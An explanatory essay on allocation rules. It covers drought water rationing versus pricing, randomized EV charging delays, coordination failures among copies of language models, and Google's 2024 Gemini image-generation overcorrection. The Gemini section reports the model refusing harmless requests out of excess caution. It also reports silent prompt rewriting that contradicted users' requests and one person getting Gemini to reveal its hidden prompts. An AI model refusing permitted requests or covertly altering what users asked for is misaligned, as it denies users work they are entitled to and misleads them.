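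This design is attractive because a planner needs only each user's past consumption. An AI agent with a table of meter readings could apply it immediately, and the total would meet the target if everyone complied. But suppliers or households that expect another such order have a reason to keep their use high in normal years, because a higher baseline makes the next cut easier. Brown's order used a year that had already passed, so nobody could inflate the baseline for that drought, though they could for a later one. The state's plans for permanent standards replaced percentage cuts from a baseline with standards based on climate, population and types of business.

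Tiers shift the burden to heavy users, but to set them the planner has to know how many people each supplier serves and how much of its water goes to homes. In California, suppliers reported their own estimates of residential use per person, and one just above a tier's threshold could lower its required cut by four percentage points by overestimating its population. Suppliers could also apply for exceptions. Those with at least four years of surface water in reserve could seek the 4% tier, and those that delivered more than 20% of their water to commercial farms could exclude that water from the calculation.

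With an equal allowance per person, the Joneses do all the cutting, because the Smiths are already far below the limit. A family in a desert town also needs more water than a family on the coast to keep the same trees alive, so an equal allowance may be less fair than it seems. The planner also has to know how many people live in every home, and households can claim residents who don't exist.

Some Californian utilities try to solve these problems with water budgets, which give each household its own allowance and charge more for any water used above it. Wietelman, Wichman and Brent (2025) studied two of these utilities in *Conservation and Distributional Consequences of Pricing Scarce Water During Droughts*. One assumed that three people lived in every home, and the other assumed four in a house and three in a condominium. Households had to contact the utility to correct the number. A family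 of five would have good reason to do so, but a couple would not, and the default sizes gave many households too large an allowance.

The formula for the outdoor part of the budget takes account of climate and lot size:

gallons per month = irrigated area in square feet × inches of water lost to evaporation and plants × a factor for the type of plants × 0.62

If a garden loses 6 inches of water in a month and the plant factor is 0.7, a household's budget includes about 2,600 gallons for a 1,000-square-foot garden and about 13,000 for a 5,000-square-foot one. Three people at 60 gallons each a day get 5,400 gallons for indoor use. Wietelman and colleagues found that these budgets shielded large users from the higher prices the utilities introduced during the drought. Adjusting allowances for gardens protects the biggest lawns, although ignoring gardens is unfair to people in hot places.

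A price lets each household decide how much water to save and equalizes the marginal cost of saving it across households, as a pollution tax does for factories cutting emissions. The planner only has to forecast how much total use will fall at a given price. If the forecast is wrong, total use misses the target and the planner has to change the price again. Cheating is difficult because the meter records all the water the utility delivers, although a household with its own well can switch to that.

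The last row of the table relies on estimates of how strongly households respond to prices. It assumes the Smiths have a low income, the Joneses have a high one, and neither family changes its indoor use. The result is close to that of the tiers, so water use per person was a reasonable guide to who could save easily in this example. But the two families are invented, and a district's average can't show which of its residents can save easily.

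Tradable rights would fix the total amount of water used instead of its price. Each household would receive a right to some amount of water and could sell what it didn't use. Someone would still have to decide how much each household receives, based on past use, household size or something else. People who expected the planner to go by past use could use more water beforehand to get a larger right, as they could before an equal percentage cut. Trading between households would also take so much time and administration that *The Value of Scarce Water* (Mansur and Olmstead, 2009) considers it probably unworkable.

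### The cost of watering on two days a week

When water is short, North American cities usually set a uniform limit on the days when people may water their gardens. California let its smaller suppliers choose between cutting water use by 25% and limiting watering to two days a week. The economists Mansur and Olmstead estimated how much such a limit costs households compared with a price that saves the same amount of water.

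Mansur and Olmstead used data on 1,082 households in 11 urban areas of the United States and Canada, collected between 1996 and 1998. Devices on the water meters recorded the flow for two weeks in a dry season and two in a wet one. Toilets, showers and sprinklers each draw water in a recognizable pattern, so the researchers who collected the data could separate indoor from outdoor use. Because the price of water differed between and within cities, Mansur and Olmstead could estimate how indoor and outdoor use each responded to price.

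No city in the data had a drought limit at the time, so the researchers simulated one. Households that would normally water more than two days a week were limited to two, and the researchers used each household's estimated demand curve to find how much it would value one more gallon. They then calculated the single price in each utility's area that would save the same total amount of water, and compared the losses under the limit and the price.

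Mansur and Olmstead gave updated results in Resources for the Future's *Use prices to conserve water when supplies are scarce*. The two-day limit would cut summer use by about 32%. Households would be willing to pay an average of $5.36 for another thousand gallons for outdoor use, almost three times what they paid, but the amount they would pay varied greatly within each city. Replacing the limit with a higher price would benefit society by an average of $96 per household each summer. The benefit ranged from $2.09 in Cambridge, Ontario, to $407.66 in Las Virgenes, a water district in California.

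The average gain from prices, $96, is a rough estimate, and only part of it comes from differences between households. In the 2009 draft, the average was $92. Of that, $56 came from letting each household save water indoors instead of outdoors, although the draft found no statistically significant effect of price on indoor use. The other $36 came from letting some households cut more than others. The estimate also depended on how Mansur and Olmstead grouped households. It rose to $118 when they used nine groups by income and lot size instead of four, and fell to about $34 when they compared each lot with others in the same city instead of with the whole sample. They also assumed that everyone would obey the limit. The gain was positive in all these versions.

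### Who would cut most under a price

The households that respond most to a price rise may not be those with the most water to spare. In the updated results, a 1% price rise reduces outdoor use by 0.79% among households with below-median incomes and lot sizes, but by only 0.42% among those above the median on both. In the example of the two families, the Joneses save far more gallons than the Smiths but give up only 36% of their garden water, compared with 57% for the Smiths.

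The 2009 draft shows that replacing a two-day limit with a price would raise the share of a city's water used by the richer households with large lots from 35% to 48%. The share used by the poorer ones with small lots would fall from 23% to 16%. Wietelman and colleagues likewise found that the lowest-income households responded most to the surcharges in California.

Economists count this shift as a gain, because the water goes to whoever will pay most for it. But richer people can pay more for the same enjoyment of a lawn, so willingness to pay is a poor measure of how much the water matters to them. Mansur and Olmstead acknowledge that allocating necessities by price can be unjust. Water is a necessity for drinking and washing, but not for filling swimming pools. Their paper cites the economist Martin Weitzman's 1977 finding that prices are better than rationing at getting a good to those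 who need it most when tastes differ widely or incomes are fairly equal, and that rationing is better in the opposite conditions.

Rebates can fix much of the problem. A drought price would bring utilities about $152 extra per household, and if they kept the money, every group would be worse off than under the watering limit. If they returned it to all households in equal rebates, the policy as a whole would favour poorer households. The rebate would not weaken the incentive to save water, as long as it didn't depend on a household's current use.

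Watering limits can also cost poorer households money. Suppliers that sell less water still have to pay for their pipes and staff. California's regulator expected suppliers to lose $500 million to $600 million in net revenue from the 2015 cuts and to recover it later through higher rates. Stanford University's *New Stanford research shows droughts can make water unaffordable for low-income households* describes cases in which poorer households' bills rose in a drought while richer households' bills fell. One likely reason is that families with large lawns can save enough water to offset a higher rate, an option that families without them don't have.

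### The case for a uniform limit

A limit of two watering days a week is easy to understand, and neighbours can see who is breaking it, at least in daylight. Customers often misunderstand prices, especially when they rise in steps with use. Many people also want everyone to share the burden in a drought. Mansur and Olmstead accept that a community may value this enough to justify the cost.

Limits are also quicker to introduce than higher prices. Most American households get their water from municipal utilities, which must go through a formal process to change their rates, and Californian law restricts what they may charge. Brown's order called for savings within months. The economist Casey Wichman, who co-wrote the study of the two Californian utilities, favours higher prices with rebates for low-income households, but considers restrictions an attractive second-best option until higher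 prices win more support.

There is evidence that mandatory limits save a lot of water. The board cited a study of Los Angeles in which voluntary restrictions reduced use by 6%, while mandatory limits combined with a price rise reduced it by 23%. A study of eight California water agencies concluded that cuts of more than 15% would probably require large price increases, strict rules or a mix of measures.

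The surcharges that Wietelman and colleagues studied give some idea of how much prices contributed in 2015. They compared the bills of about 37,000 households with a machine-learning forecast of what each would have used without the drought measures. By a rough calculation, households' response to the higher prices accounted for only about a fifth of the water they saved. Wietelman and colleagues attribute most of the rest to other measures, such as watering limits and appeals to save.

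## Car chargers that must not all start at once

When the price of water rises, some households save a lot of water and others a little, because people differ. Machines that follow a price may all respond in the same way. Some British electricity suppliers charge less at night, which draws demand away from the early evening peak. The charger for a car plugged in at 6 pm can wait for the cheap rate. This rule is sensible for any one household, but if every charger follows it, they all start in the same minute.

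Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, collected data from 96 British homes where software scheduled charging for the cheapest hours of the electricity tariff, typically between 23:30 and 05:30. They used the data to simulate two local networks of 120 and 205 homes. When few homes had electric cars, charging was spread over the night. When 20% to 30% had them, a new peak appeared at about 1 am, roughly as high as the evening one. Above 30%, the new peak was higher than the evening peak, and in the worst cases it was 2.4 to 4 times as high. The tariff still moved charging out of the evening, but it no longer protected the local cables and transformers from overload.

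### A random delay of up to ten minutes

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* apply to most home and workplace chargers sold in Great Britain since June 30, 2022. A new charger must be preset to charge outside the weekday peaks (8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm), though the owner can change or remove this setting. It must also delay each start or change in power by a new random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second. The maximum delay must be remotely adjustable up to 1,800 seconds, and the owner can cancel any delay. Chargers skip the delay when they are providing grid-balancing services that need a quick response.

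The UK Government said in a consultation response that many car chargers switching at the same moment could destabilize the grid, particularly after a power cut. A minister gave Parliament the example of chargers all responding to a drop in electricity prices (Parallel Parliament, 2021). The government's solution was to delay the switching, much as smart meters already did. Many respondents worried that a delay would annoy drivers, so the government chose a default of ten minutes rather than 30 and let owners override it.

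If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each start together, they add 700 MW of demand in one step. If each charger first waits a random time of up to 600 seconds, about 167 start each second and demand rises by about 1.2 MW per second, which gives power stations and batteries time to respond. Over 1,800 seconds, the rise is only 0.4 MW per second. The delay does not lower the peak, because the chargers still draw 700 MW once they are all running.

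With enough cars, even the ramp left by random delays becomes a problem. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, has warned that synchronized charging could cause a step of 1.7 to 3.6 GW, and that randomization would soften it but still leave rapid ramps of several gigawatts. Spread over ten minutes, 3.6 GW is 6 MW per second. The government expected it might have to lengthen the default delay as electric cars became more common, and the Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?* asks for new ways to smooth demand without inconveniencing drivers.

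A longer delay may not lower the peak either. Suppose each of the 100,000 cars needs three hours of charging and the cheap rate lasts six hours, from 23:30 to 05:30. If each charger waits for a random time of up to three hours, every car has started by 02:30 and none has finished, so demand still reaches 700 MW. If each charger instead chooses at random between starting at 23:30 and starting at 02:30, demand stays close to 350 MW all night. The peak depends on how the random choice affects total demand, which a single charger has no information about. Samende and colleagues propose paying the companies that manage many chargers to keep their combined demand between 40% and 70% of an allotted capacity.

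Random choice also ignores need. A nurse who has to leave at 4 am is as likely to get the 02:30 start as someone who won't drive until Saturday, and would then leave with half the charge. A scheduler that knew when people were leaving could give the nurse the earlier slot, but drivers would then have a reason to say they were leaving early. A ten-minute delay seldom matters this much, and people in a hurry can cancel it. But if the owners of 20,000 of the 100,000 chargers cancelled it, demand would again jump by 140 MW at once.

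### The El Farol bar

The economist Brian Arthur described the general problem using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. In the version in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), each of *N* people decides every week whether to go, without consulting the others. Going is enjoyable only if attendance stays below some limit. Any forecast that everyone believes will be wrong. For example, if everyone expects a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is crowded.

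Suppose 60 of 100 agents should attend. If all agents apply the same deterministic rule to the same information, either 0 or 100 attend. If each attends with probability 0.6, independently of the others, about 60 attend, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9.

If 60 is a strict limit, random attendance still exceeds it on about 46% of evenings. Lowering the probability to 0.5 reduces this to less than 2%, but leaves ten places empty on average. Someone therefore has to decide how much capacity to leave unused to guard against overload.

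The agents' choices also have to be independent. If each agent attends with probability *p* and any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, then:

variance of attendance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 100 agents and a *p* of 0.6, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation of attendance from 5 to 16. At a correlation of 1, it is 49, because all the agents do the same thing. Average attendance is 60 in every case, so an agent can choose at the right rate while the group keeps missing its target.

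### Fifty copies of one model on two roads

Copies of the same language model can make choices with a correlation close to 1. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, choose between two identical roads on each of 60 simulated days. A road used by a share *s* of the drivers took 20 + 80*s* minutes, so an even split took everyone 60 minutes. Drivers who chose by coin toss would average 60.8 minutes.

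Agents that knew only their own recent travel times averaged 96 minutes, and almost all of them switched roads together every morning. Reports of the previous day's travel times on both roads lowered the average to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road lowered it to 64. Ezaki and colleagues then added a one-sentence warning to the tip that many drivers were expected to see it and switch. The average rose to 95 minutes, with about 96% of the agents on one road. Most stayed there, apparently because they expected the others to leave. When 47 agents used one road and 3 the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

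The warning helped when only some agents received it. In groups of 20, warning five agents and giving the rest the travel times produced an average of 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody was warned and 95 when everyone was. Claude Haiku and Gemini models also followed the tip less after the warning, but they did not settle on one road.

Groups of 20 people who got the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split between the roads. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, and the agents averaged 80.

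Accurate information can produce the same crowding. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine agents each had one last chance to complete a job. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. A status report listed A as unavailable, but the agents also saw a record of a job that A had just completed. Four of the five models sent nearly every job to A, so only about six jobs were finished and B was almost idle. If each agent had chosen A with probability 0.74, about 7.4 jobs would have been finished on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, even when told that nine agents were competing. When only six jobs were waiting, the crowding did no harm because A could process them all.

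Mori and Johnson tested language models on the El Farol problem in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026). With four agents and room for two, groups of smaller models overloaded the bar in 53.8% of rounds and groups of larger ones in 72.5%. Agents that tossed coins would have overloaded it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson attribute the excess to agents reasoning alike. They warn that other differences, such as the personalities they gave the agents, confound the comparison between small and large models.

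Incentives may explain much of the excess over coin tossing. The prompts told each agent to maximize its own score, and the rules gave it a point for going when there was room or for staying away when the bar was overfull. In equilibrium, selfish players who choose independently would each go about 65% of the time and overload the bar in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded it slightly less often, so only the larger models' result clearly needs another explanation.

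Newer models can sometimes choose differently from their copies. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told models that they were playing one-round games against copies of themselves, without communication. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in most two-player games, including ones in which the players had to choose different actions. Several smaller open models did well when the players had to choose the same action, but scored close to the worst possible result when they had to choose different ones. The researchers did not test the two stronger models in larger teams because of the cost.

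Giving agents different labels may not stop them from making the same choice. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents labelled "Leader" and "Follower" kept choosing the same target because the labels did not specify which agent should take which target. Mixing different models does not reliably solve the problem either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that model diversity increased overload when resources were scarce.

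### Counts and percentages

The way software describes a group to its members can also change what they do together. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a circle and let each move forwards, move back or stay after reading where the others were. GPT agents gathered when they read a short numerical summary, but not when they read a histogram. With the larger of two step sizes, Claude agents gathered when they read the histogram, but not the summary.

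For goals about populations, the difference between a count and a percentage matters most. In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked models whether to give money to a partner whom some participants had reported for keeping a donation. They varied the number of reports and the stated population (40, 200 or 1,000). When the prompt gave the number of reports without a percentage, the models responded to that number, but Wu and Xiao detected no additional effect of population size. Five reports are 12.5% of a population of 40 and 0.5% of 1,000, but the models did not seem to calculate the percentages themselves. When the prompt also gave the percentage, both model families tested took population size into account.

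An agent with a goal about a share may therefore need to be shown the share itself. The contrast between formats is more dependable than the exact responses. In the same experiments, one model's rate of giving to a partner it had no information about rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name had not changed.

### Asking a model to act with a probability of 0.6

Models often can't follow an instruction such as "attend with probability 0.6", the obvious prompt if random choice is the remedy. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. When asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. The training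 that turns a raw model into an assistant made the problem worse.

Asking for more randomness can help. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string and then use it to choose. For example, a model might add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by ten, and attend if the remainder is 5 or less. In choices between two options with unequal probabilities, the method cut the error by 92% for GPT-4o and 98% for DeepSeek-R1.

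Jang and colleagues, by contrast, found that step-by-step sampling instructions barely helped GPT-4o, because they relied on a random number that the model itself had to pick. A long string works better because combining many characters cancels out their biases. If each character's code has a 75% chance of being odd and the codes are independent, the sum of ten codes is odd with a probability within 0.05 percentage points of 50%. Prompts don't work equally well for every model. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, got better results from a small model by training it with a reward that depended on a whole group of its answers.

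Even a model that acts at the right rate may not act independently of its copies. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of four copies had to get the share taking part as close as possible to one third. Each prompt contained an irrelevant identifier made of a long string of digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat it as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each copy had its own random identifier, this worked about as well as independent random choice. When all four had the same identifier, all four copies made the same choice in about 90% of groups, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

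Ezaki and colleagues then told each agent to take part at random with probability 1/3, independently of the others. With a shared identifier, 61% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of the Gemini groups were still unanimous. Without an identifier, GPT-6 Sol took part 3% of the time and Gemini never did.

A more reliable method is to have ordinary software draw a random number for each agent. In all 768 answers to prompts that included a private random number, the three models tested took part if the number was below 1/3 and otherwise did not.

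The experiment with two servers confirms that the numbers have to differ within a group. GPT-6.1 Sol finished an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent had its own number, and 5.12 when all nine agents in a group had the same one. Ezaki and colleagues used the same prompts in both conditions and changed only how they grouped them, and the overall share of jobs sent to server A was almost the same.

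Some models also need instructions for using the number. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored it until the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and the rest to choose A. Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol both followed that rule exactly and finished an average of 7.46 out of a possible eight jobs. They fell short because the count of agents with numbers below 0.22 varied from group to group.

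## Google's image generator and a range of people in every picture

Random choice can give a population the right mix, but it ignores what each member needs. This is a problem for image generators because many users say whom they want to see. In early February 2024, Google added image generation, including images of people, to its Gemini chatbot. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that requests for Vikings and for soldiers of the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's armed forces, produced people of various races, and that requests for popes produced women. Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

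Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests that named a kind of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or referred to a particular culture or period. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

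Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back 'in a few weeks'* (2024) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI research division, as saying the company had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly". The pause on Gemini's images of people lasted longer than he hoped. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) had to leave Gemini out of the tests in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, which appeared in July, because it was not drawing people.

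### OpenAI's change to DALL-E 2

Google was trying to correct a skew that other companies had already encountered. Image generators learn from pictures in which some kinds of people appear much more often than others, and they tend to draw doctors as men and nurses as women. In July 2022, OpenAI changed its generator DALL·E 2 to counter this. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the change applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

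The announcement did not explain the technique, but according to a New Scientist report in the AI Incident Database, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company modified users' prompts. Gemini seems to have worked similarly. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* describes how Peter Gostev, an AI expert, got Gemini to reveal the prompts it submitted for pictures. These prompts mentioned different ethnicities that the user had not written.

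OpenAI's condition exempts prompts that name a race, such as "a white veterinarian", but not prompts that only imply a gender or a race, such as "a pope" or "a Viking". OpenAI's figure measures only how often users noticed diversity, not how often the change wrongly altered a picture.

### Across the service, within a set, or in every picture

A goal such as "show both men and women" can apply to all the pictures a service makes, to the set it returns for one request, or to each picture.

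A service can show equal numbers of men and women overall without showing any user a mix. If half the requests for "a doctor" return four men and the other half return four women, the totals are equal. Choosing the gender at random for each picture helps, but on average one in eight sets of four pictures will still contain only men or only women (2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8). To guarantee a mix, the software has to assign genders across each set, for example two men and two women.

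Requiring each picture to show a range of people makes sense only if the picture shows a group. In Raghavan's two examples, a single picture of football players can show a range of people, but it takes several pictures to show a range of people walking dogs.

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas et al., 2026) compared the mix of people across all of a model's pictures with the mix within each set. The researchers trained the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to cover five racial categories, and had it draw a set of 16 pictures for each of 200 occupations. As measured by an independent classifier, the overall balance rose from 0.49 to 0.77, where 1 means that the categories are equally common across all the pictures. But the share of sets containing all five categories rose only from 9% to 19%. A generator that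 was equally likely to draw each category for every occupation would have reached 86%. The overall score can miss skews within sets because opposite skews for different occupations can cancel out when all the pictures are counted together.

Onoda and colleagues also proved that scoring pictures one at a time can't reward this kind of coverage. Suppose a generator draws a woman with probability *q* and otherwise a man, and the score is the number of genders that appear in a set of *k* pictures. The expected score is:

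[1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ] + [1 − *q*ᵏ]

When *k* is 1, this equals 1 whatever *q* is, so changing the generator's mix doesn't raise it. When *k* is 2, it equals 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*). That is 1.32 if 20% of the people are women, and it reaches its maximum of 1.5 at 50%. In the experiment, training that scored each picture separately raised the classifier's score for the overall mix only from 0.49 to 0.52.

Anyone who sets a goal of "more variety" also has to specify what should vary. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare the diversity of two sets of four pictures of everyday things. Their answers matched the intended one 30% of the time when the question named no attribute, and 82.5% when it named one, such as the colour of apples.

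### A rule attached to every request

Suppose a service draws one person for each of 1,000 requests. In 800 of them, such as "a doctor", the user leaves the gender open, and the model draws a man 80% of the time. Another 150 requests call for a man ("a pope") and 50 call for a woman ("a nun"). The service wants half its pictures to show women, and it can add "man" or "woman" to a request before passing it to the model. The model always follows the added word, even when the rest of the request calls for the other gender.

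| Rule | Men | Women | Pictures that contradict the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 790 | 210 | 0 |
| Add either word at random to every request | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Add either word at random to the 800 open requests | 550 | 450 | 0 |
| Add "woman" to 450 open requests and "man" to 350 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The rule for every request gives the wrong picture to 100 of the 200 users who wanted something specific, and to no one else. Someone who counted only the men and women in the pictures would miss these errors, and so would an engineer who tested the rule only on prompts like "a doctor".

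Limiting the rule to open requests removes the errors but leaves the total slightly uneven, because more users asked for men than for women. In the last row, the service corrects this by drawing more women than men as doctors. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the service wanted an even total, since a user who asks for a doctor has little reason to care how many other users asked for men.

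Both of the better rules depend on identifying which requests leave traits such as gender open. A list of forbidden words could flag "a male nurse" as specifying a man, but recognizing that "a pope" implies one takes knowledge of the world.

Wan and colleagues tested instructions that ask for diversity within a single picture. They collected 756 examples of groups who took part in historical events and asked for pictures of each group's faces, with and without phrases such as "from diverse gender / racial groups". For every picture, they checked which of seven racial categories appeared and whether each should have. Adding the phrases lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy from 65% to about 56%. When a language model first looked up the group's history on Wikipedia and added the facts to the prompt, accuracy rose to 69%, even with the diversity request still included. Removing that request would not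 have made the pictures historically reliable, because the model also made many mistakes without it.

### Measuring too little and too much diversity

Friedrich and colleagues designed a benchmark, DivBench, to detect both kinds of error. It has 60 prompts in three categories:

- 20 leave gender and race open, such as "farmer", "CEO" and "housekeeper".
- 20 have an assigned gender, such as "pope", "nun" and "actress".
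- 20 have an assigned race, such as "samurai", "Viking" and "Maasai person".

The researchers checked the assignments against sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata. A gender or race could follow from a word's meaning, an institution's rules or the historical record. For example, a prompt for a US president counts as male because there has been no female US president.

They generated 100 pictures per prompt with each of nine models: four versions of Stable Diffusion, two of Flux, DALL-E 3, Imagen 3 and Adobe Firefly. Another AI model, LLaVA, labelled the people in the pictures as male or female and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western. The benchmark compares these labels with the acceptable ones:

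- precision = correct labels / labels in the pictures
- recall = correct labels / all acceptable labels
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low precision means too much diversity, and low recall means too little. If a model draws only Western farmers, its precision for race is 1 but its recall is 1/4, because all four races are acceptable. If it draws both male and female popes, its recall for gender is 1 but its precision is 1/2. F1 combines the two measures and is 0.4 for the farmers and 0.67 for the popes.

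Nearly all the models had high precision, so they rarely drew people who contradicted the prompt. Recall varied widely, and most models drew a narrow range of people for open prompts. Firefly had the highest recall but lower precision, because it was more likely than the others to add diversity where it didn't belong. It still had the highest F1, followed by DALL-E 3. One reason may be that, as in the example of the farmers and popes, drawing only one of four acceptable races lowers F1 more than adding a wrong gender does.

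Friedrich and colleagues then tried three ways to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 more diverse. One pushed each picture towards a randomly chosen gender and race, whatever the prompt. The other two first had a language model, Llama 3, complete a sentence about the gender and descent of the person in the prompt. Both repeated this several times and took a majority vote on which attributes to vary. One then steered the image model as it generated the picture, and the other wrote the attributes into the prompt.

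| Method | Reads the prompt's context? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random steering | No | More diverse, but low precision |
| Steering guided by Llama 3 | Yes | Second-highest precision and F1 |
| Prompt rewriting guided by Llama 3 | Yes | Highest precision, recall and F1 |

In this test, prompt rewriting, which OpenAI used and Gemini seems to have used, gave the best results once a language model had considered what each prompt implied. That step improved accuracy without making the images from open prompts less diverse.

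DivBench is small, and some of its categories are debatable, such as its listing of "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts with an assigned race. Its formulas, read literally, also measure which labels appear, not how often, so one woman among 100 farmers would produce the same recall as 50. This makes DivBench better at finding missing or misplaced groups than at checking whether a service meets a target share.

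### Image models in 2026

Two years after Google's pause, some leading models still drew a narrow range of people. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) gave four prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and generated 1,600 pictures with each model. An automatic classifier labelled 96% of the people in Google's pictures and 97% of those in OpenAI's as white. It labelled 94% of the people in Google's pictures as women and 71% of those in OpenAI's as men.

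Small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects on OpenAI's model. "A human being" produced men 99% of the time, while "someone" produced women 72.5% of the time. Pooling the two companies' pictures gives 61.5% women, which is much more balanced than Google's own figure. Balestrio tested the developer versions of the models, so chatbots built on them may behave differently if they rewrite prompts. None of the audit's prompts specified who should appear, so it could detect too little diversity but not too much.

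The variety a model shows for neutral prompts can shrink sharply when the prompt contains a loaded word. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored eight open models on the variety of gender, age and race in their pictures, from 0 (everyone alike) to 1 (all categories equally common). SDXL had the best score for neutral prompts, 0.82, but when words such as "professional", "poor" or "successful" were added, its score for prompts at the 10th percentile was only 0.29. Flux scored lower on neutral prompts, at 0.69, but barely changed with the added words, scoring 0.67.

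Newer methods are designed to apply diversity only where a prompt leaves it open. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that leaves a prompt alone if it already specifies the attribute being diversified. For neutral prompts, the method removes the model's own signal for that attribute and inserts a chosen one. It reduced the average gap between groups by up to 87% in tests on four models. Onoda and colleagues' training method has no such filter, and they warn that its target of an even split between groups does not suit prompts whose context implies a particular group.

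A service can also ask users what they want to vary. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, trained a language model to turn a prompt and a request for variation into several different prompts. For pictures of people at a table with laptops, one user wanted to vary the people's ethnicity, and another wanted to vary the laptops and the camera angle. Across four image models, the method made sets of pictures 2.3 times as varied in the way requested, while their match with the original prompt fell by less than 2%. The method doesn't change the default pictures for people who don't ask, so it would not by itself correct a skew across the whole service.

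### Bias or overcorrection?

Critics cited Gemini's refusals, as well as its popes and Vikings, as evidence of bias against white people. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reports that Gemini would produce a glamour shot of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple, but not of a white one. A US executive order in the Federal Register (2025) states that a major AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers because its training put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy.

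Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* quotes Google's reply that showing a wide range of people is "generally a good thing" for a service with users around the world, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* gives two reasons for rewriting prompts. A chatbot often doesn't know who is using it or who they expect to see, so offering several options makes it more likely that one will suit them. Rewriting also compensates for a lack of diversity in the training data.

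For the historical pictures, the evidence suggests a rule for variety that ignored context. Google admitted this, the prompts that Gostev obtained contained added ethnicities, and random steering produced the same kind of error in DivBench. The executive order's account partly fits, since a rule that overrides a request puts variety ahead of accuracy in that case. But the errors don't show that Google intended to do so. An engineer who worried only about too little diversity could have caused them by forgetting to test prompts like "a pope".

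Adding ethnicities to a prompt changes a picture but doesn't block it, so it doesn't explain the refusals. Raghavan blamed excessive caution and wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group. Platformer also thought the refusals were more likely a bug than a policy. But general caution about ethnicity would have blocked the request for a Chinese couple too. Raghavan did not explain why Gemini treated requests for white people differently, and the public evidence doesn't establish the cause.

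## ChatGPT's restrictions for all users and the move to age prediction

An image generator can often infer from a prompt whom the user wants to see, but a chatbot usually has less evidence of whether the person typing is a child or in danger. In 2025, OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT more cautious with everyone. It then began to sort users by estimated age.

OpenAI was facing lawsuits over deaths. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who took his own life in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.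 In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million, and 0.15% of that is about 1.35 million people.

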